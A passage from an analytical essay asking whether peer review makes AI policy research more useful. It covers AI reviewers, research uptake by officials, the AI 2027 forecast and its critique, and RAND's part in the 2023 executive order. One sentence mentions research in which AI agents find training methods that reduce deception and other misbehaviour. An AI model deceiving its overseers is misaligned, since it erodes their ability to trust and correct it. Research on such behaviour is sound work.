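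The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers were responding to Righetti's report and estimating the parameters of its model, so they may have stayed close to its numbers. An error in the model's structure could also affect everyone's answers. Collecting the reviewers' estimates before they read the author's would be more informative, although it takes longer and requires more work from them. Lone attackers have also caused too few epidemics, if any, for anyone to check the estimates against events.

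### AI as author and reviewer

AI could change the trade-off by making research faster to produce. Suppose a report takes six months to write and two to review, so review takes a quarter of the total time. If AI analysts like those RAND is developing cut the writing to one month, review would take two-thirds. Authors in a hurry would then have more to gain from skipping review, and reviewers would have more drafts to read. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech concluded from a study of scientists that the bottleneck in research was already moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

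AI reviewers would ease this problem if they were good enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on answers, and the test kept only judgements they felt strongly about. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced human and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

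These scores measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and the test covers proposals rather than finished reports. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Still, the scores give a think tank little reason to replace an expert reviewer with a model.

AI does much better when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. Policy research has few such benchmarks, since no automatic test can show whether a recommendation is wise.

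Parts of review are nevertheless closer to this kind of task. A model could recalculate every percentage in a draft, look for sentences that contradict the argument, and compare each citation with its source. These checks might have caught RAND's arithmetic error and the reversed sentence in the GovAI paper within minutes, and a forum author could run them as cheaply as RAND could. A person would still have to check the results, as the EA Forum author found when Gemini wrongly confirmed who ran a review service. Human reviewers could then spend more time on whether the study can support its conclusion.

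### Why these cases give no error rate

These examples don't show how often each process fails. The publications are well known partly because people argued about them, and policy papers whose citations all check out rarely attract that kind of attention. Different examples could make either process look better.

The two processes also leave different records. The public never hears about the mistakes that RAND reviewers catch before release, so review is publicly blamed for the errors it misses but gets no credit for these. A forum's corrections are public, but they cover only the errors that someone noticed. Counting known errors would therefore partly measure how closely people had looked. The type of work differs too, and a controlled experiment can go wrong in ways that an opinion piece cannot.

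To compare the two processes fairly, researchers would take random samples of RAND reports and forum posts on similar questions, remove the authors' names and the formatting, and have the same specialists check all of them against an agreed definition of a serious error. If fast work were right 70% of the time and reviewed work 90%, as in the invented figures used earlier, they would need about 60 publications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND may also start with better drafts, so to learn how much of the difference came from review, they would also need the drafts that RAND sent to its reviewers.

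## What makes policymakers use research

Officials may read and cite an accurate report without it changing their decisions. *Using conjoint analysis to develop a system of scoring policymakers' use of research* (Makkar, Williamson and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes four ways health policymakers use research. Instrumental use directly informs a decision, conceptual use changes how an official understands a problem, tactical use supports a position the official already holds, and imposed use satisfies a rule that requires research. A citation can come from any of the four, so citations alone cannot show that research changed a decision.

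### Whether late work is ignored

Most research on timing relies on asking people about it. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) reviews 145 studies from 2000 to 2012, mostly about health policy. It counts how many studies mentioned each factor as helping or hindering the use of evidence.

| Factor | Studies calling it a barrier | Studies calling it a help |
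|---|---|---|
| Access to research and its dissemination | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing and opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Relationship with policymakers | 8 | 39 |

Bad timing was a common complaint, but it came up in only 29% of the studies, less often than poor access or unclear findings. The count does not include peer review as a separate factor, but academic journals came up as a problem in some studies because the pressure to publish in them gives researchers different priorities from policymakers.

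The counts show which factors people talk about, not how much each one matters. Oliver and colleagues did not weight the studies or assess their quality. Most studies relied on perceptions, and where researchers took part, they often outnumbered officials. Researchers may prefer to blame timing when an official simply disagreed with them.

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured what officials did. They worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities, which held a convention for mayors in 2016. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the experiment to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters. A presenter explained studies showing that such letters get more people to pay, and handed out a short policy brief. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came.

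The researchers checked 15 to 24 months later which municipalities were sending the letters. In the control group, 32% were sending them, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Most invited mayors didn't attend, so the invitation itself raised adoption by only about 4 points. The oldest study presented dated from 1996, so research two decades old could still change policy once someone explained it to a mayor.

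However, a mayor can start sending letters in any month and at little cost, while a legislator has to vote on a bill on a particular day. Hjort and colleagues' result suggests that late research can still affect decisions that officials are free to make at any time, but it does not help an author whose work arrives after a vote.

Legislators and think tanks also cite a lot of old research. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, analysed 424,199 references in US congressional documents and publications from 121 ideological think tanks. On average, the papers were about ten years old when cited. Among papers with at least two policy citations, only 6.7% were cited by both the left and the right, compared with the 14.1% expected if party made no difference. Papers cited by both sides tended to be older than the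 rest and were less likely to be preprints, which researchers release before peer review.

That could mean politicians trust reviewed papers more, but older papers have also had more time to get through review and collect citations. Furnas and Wang describe their results as correlations. They also counted citations to scientific papers, so their results cannot show whether Congress prefers a RAND report to a blog post. Computer science had one of the lowest rates of citation by both sides, at 20 to 25% of what would be expected by chance.

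Research that comes too late for the decision it was written for can still inform another one years later, if its findings remain true.

### Whether review earns trust

Few researchers have tested whether policymakers trust a finding more because it was peer reviewed. One experiment came fairly close, although its participants were members of an advocacy group, not officials. The group sent them different versions of a message asking them to take part in a regulatory decision. Mentioning evidence from peer-reviewed sources raised participation by about 1 percentage point among general activists but lowered it by 4 to 5 points among experts.

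There is much better evidence that the name on the cover affects how credible policy analysts find research. In *Do think tanks matter?* (UBC Okanagan, 2016), Carey Doberstein, a Canadian political scientist, asked provincial policy analysts to rate the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and income tax, and randomly changed the named author. Analysts found a paper from the Fraser Institute, a think tank, far more credible when they thought an academic had written it. They found a university economist's study much less credible when it carried the name of another think tank. A replication in three more provinces supported the finding, and analysts gave especially low ratings to organisations they saw as ideological.

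The academic label may have raised ratings partly because analysts associate universities with peer review. But Doberstein did not test whether analysts rate a think tank paper higher when told it has been reviewed, which is what RAND would need to know. The think tanks in the experiment also had clear political leanings, so the penalty might be smaller for RAND. The analysts rated only summaries, so the results do not show which research they would have used in their work.

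Officials in other countries described similar habits in interviews. In *Factors influencing the utilization of research findings by health policy-makers*, a study from Mali, one participant said of papers in the Lancet or Science that "right away we jump on it". Peer review alone cannot explain that reaction, because thousands of journals that don't get it are also peer reviewed. Another participant trusted research because it came from the World Health Organization (WHO). *Translating evidence into policy* reports that policymakers in Nepal preferred WHO's estimates of disease to those of another institute that used the same method, because WHO had long been the government's partner.

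Personal reputation also matters. Haynes, Derrick and colleagues (2012) interviewed 26 Australian civil servants, ministers and advisers for *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*. The interviewees wanted researchers with an excellent academic reputation, pragmatism, integrity and an understanding of how government works. Peer review can help researchers build an academic reputation, but it doesn't teach them how government works.

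Some officials respond to the quality of a study. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 Brazilian municipal officials the results of research on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result, and more if the study had a larger sample. Larger studies also changed their beliefs more, though about a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs at all. The experiment did not vary whether a study had been reviewed. Respected universities and a trusted association had organised both experiments, and Hjort and colleagues say that officials might respond differently to information from a think tank.

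Politics can outweigh these factors. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024) reports a survey of about 3,500 US political elites and public servants, in which 61.2% of Democrats considered the National Academies very trustworthy on public policy, compared with 22.8% of Republicans. The Academies review their reports at least as formally as RAND does. That review may increase trust in them, but a large partisan gap remains.

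Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, give a useful account of why good review may not be enough. They studied how research on water, farming, climate and fisheries reached decision makers, and concluded that it needed three qualities:

- Salience: the information is relevant to a decision and comes at the right time, neither too early nor too late.
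- Credibility: the audience believes that it is technically sound. People who cannot check this themselves judge it by the process, the participants and the organisation's record.
- Legitimacy: the audience believes that the process was fair and took account of its interests and views.

Each quality has to reach some minimum, however strong the others are. In the earlier three-factor calculation, by contrast, a high score on timing can partly offset a low score on credibility, and vice versa.

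Raising one quality can also lower another. Keeping officials at a distance makes researchers' work look more independent, but they may answer a question that no official is asking, while involving officials improves the question but may lead critics to suspect political influence. The same project's journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30 case studies. Case studies can show how such tensions arise but not how often, and none of these was about AI.

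### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it on its own website in April 2025. The writer Scott Alexander turned it into a month-by-month story, and the team added five appendices of supporting research. The scenario had no formal peer review, but the team said hundreds of people had read drafts, some only in part.

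In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he said, meaning Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed the week before. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes the exchange. According to Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan complained publicly when Kokotajlo later moved the forecast back. Vance's statement is clearer evidence that a policymaker read the scenario, since Krishnan could have objected after seeing only the headlines.

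*AI 2027* reached Vice President JD Vance but did not lead to the policy its authors wanted. In an interview, Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. SE Gyges argued that many readers took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. Two months after the interview, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

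Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI forecasts, thinks *AI 2027* had far more influence. He wrote that many of its talking points had turned up in Washington and that national policy rested on an unsound idea of when human-level AI would arrive. But AI companies had been making similar predictions for years, and Marcus cites no document or decision traceable to the scenario. The public record supports conceptual use at most.

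The best-known criticism of the forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025. Its pseudonymous author, a computational physicist, went through the code used to predict when AI would become a superhuman coder. One of the two methods used the length of tasks that AI can complete. It started with 15-minute tasks and assumed that this length would first double in 4.5 months. In one version, which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

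The total time for all the doublings is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so AI reaches any task length by then, however short the tasks it starts with. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date in the simulations was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The model also used a fixed value for the 10%, with no uncertainty, although it was one of the most important numbers.

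titotal thought this version of the model had little justification. One argument for it, about how quickly companies release their models, in fact pointed the other way, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, agreed to remove it. Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared and promised several other changes. The authors still considered their model the least bad one available, and said that publishing it allowed others to criticise it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a response to the dispute, welcomed the substance of the criticism but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data.

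The authors then revised their forecast repeatedly. By late 2025 they had moved it later, which is what annoyed Krishnan. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagreed about whether the trend would speed up in this way. They added methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

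In November the forecast returned to 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. By their calculation, this put the acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario. They published quickly because they considered the topic urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

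This is a good record of public correction. It does not show that the original model was sound, since the new forecast rests on different evidence, or that policymakers kept up. Vance spoke about the scenario a month before titotal's critique appeared, and an official who read the scenario only once would have missed every later change.

The team's next proposal, *AI 2040*, recommends that the US and China agree to slow down. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience would probably not listen.

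### A newsletter writer in the White House

Dean Ball wrote about AI policy in a newsletter called Hyperdimensional. In April 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hired him as a senior adviser on AI. He helped draft *Winning the Race*, which the administration released in July, and left the government the following month.

Ball therefore had a more direct effect on policy than most people who write reports, reviewed or not. The newsletter had no formal review, but it gave officials a large sample of Ball's judgement on current questions. Ball's experience at established think tanks, including the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, was also a qualification. Ball's views were also closer to the administration's than those of the *AI 2027* team, which may have mattered more than where either published.

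The appointment shows that a government can use quickly published writing to choose a person, and then rely on that person's advice rather than on any particular post. One case cannot show that writing a newsletter is a good way into government, since many people write about AI policy online and never get such an offer.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND's part in President Joe Biden's executive order on AI also seems to have depended on people. The order, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their safety tests and on how they protected model weights. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting it, including these reporting requirements. Its sources were a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting.

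Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that the reporting requirements closely matched Open Philanthropy's priorities. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics worried that a few wealthy donors were using a respected institution to direct the government's attention to catastrophic risks.

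RAND's spokesperson replied that the organisation exists to research important topics and share its analysis and expertise with policymakers. According to Politico, Jason Matheny had given staff a similar answer at the recorded meeting, saying that officials were asking RAND to analyse catastrophic risks from AI and that it would be irresponsible to refuse.

The dates make it unlikely that peer-reviewed reports were the main source of RAND's influence on the order. The reviewed version of its report on model weights came out in May 2024, after Biden had signed the order. Its biological red-team study had released only preliminary results, two weeks before the signing. RAND may have given officials other analyses privately, some of them reviewed, but the public evidence is of experts advising officials directly. Matheny had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House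 before joining RAND, so some of the officials were former colleagues.

Matheny attributes only a small part of RAND's influence to review. In the interview with Schneider, he said that most of the people who bring questions to RAND are civil servants, who stay in their jobs when administrations change and may spend 20 years on the same problem. He also said that RAND had kept its credibility with both parties, and that people generally see its staff as "a set of nerds" who want to get the facts right. As chief executive, Matheny has every reason to present RAND well, but his account fits the research on trust, in which long relationships and a good reputation matter a lot.

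Matheny also recalled asking Andrew Marshall, a famous RAND strategist, which of RAND's methods had mattered most. Marshall chose war games, because officials who took part learned that some of their assumptions were unrealistic. Much of this work is classified, so if Marshall was right, the public never sees some of RAND's most effective work.

Peer review does not settle the question about donors, because someone has usually chosen and paid for a report's subject before reviewers see it. A donor can influence policy by funding many sound reports on one risk and none on another. Matheny's assurance that RAND owns its results answers the charge that funders dictate conclusions, but not the question of who sets the agenda. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the dispute was mostly about legitimacy, while review helps with credibility. RAND could better answer concerns about legitimacy by publishing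 who proposed each project and which projects it turned down.

Some policymakers did ask for peer review. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was preparing to fund AI safety research. They complained that work in the field often lacked evidence or cited research that had not undergone robust review, such as academic peer review. The letter did not name RAND, but Politico reported that a planned partnership with RAND had prompted it. RAND's internal review process had evidently not reassured everyone in Congress.

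The order itself lasted less than 15 months, because President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

RAND's report on model weights has had a more traceable effect on a company. The report defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities in its models, and used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect them. It recommended security in line with RAND's second level for models that could help with serious cyberattacks, and in line with the fourth level for models that could fully automate AI research.

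The company did more than cite the report, since it built RAND's scale into its own rules. Even so, a recommendation in a framework does not prove that the company spent more on security than it otherwise would have. Review may have made the report easier to adopt, but there are other explanations. RAND interviewed the companies' security staff, and many of the studies Oliver and colleagues collected describe this sort of collaboration as helpful. The report also gave companies a ready-made scale when they were writing their first safety frameworks and needed one.
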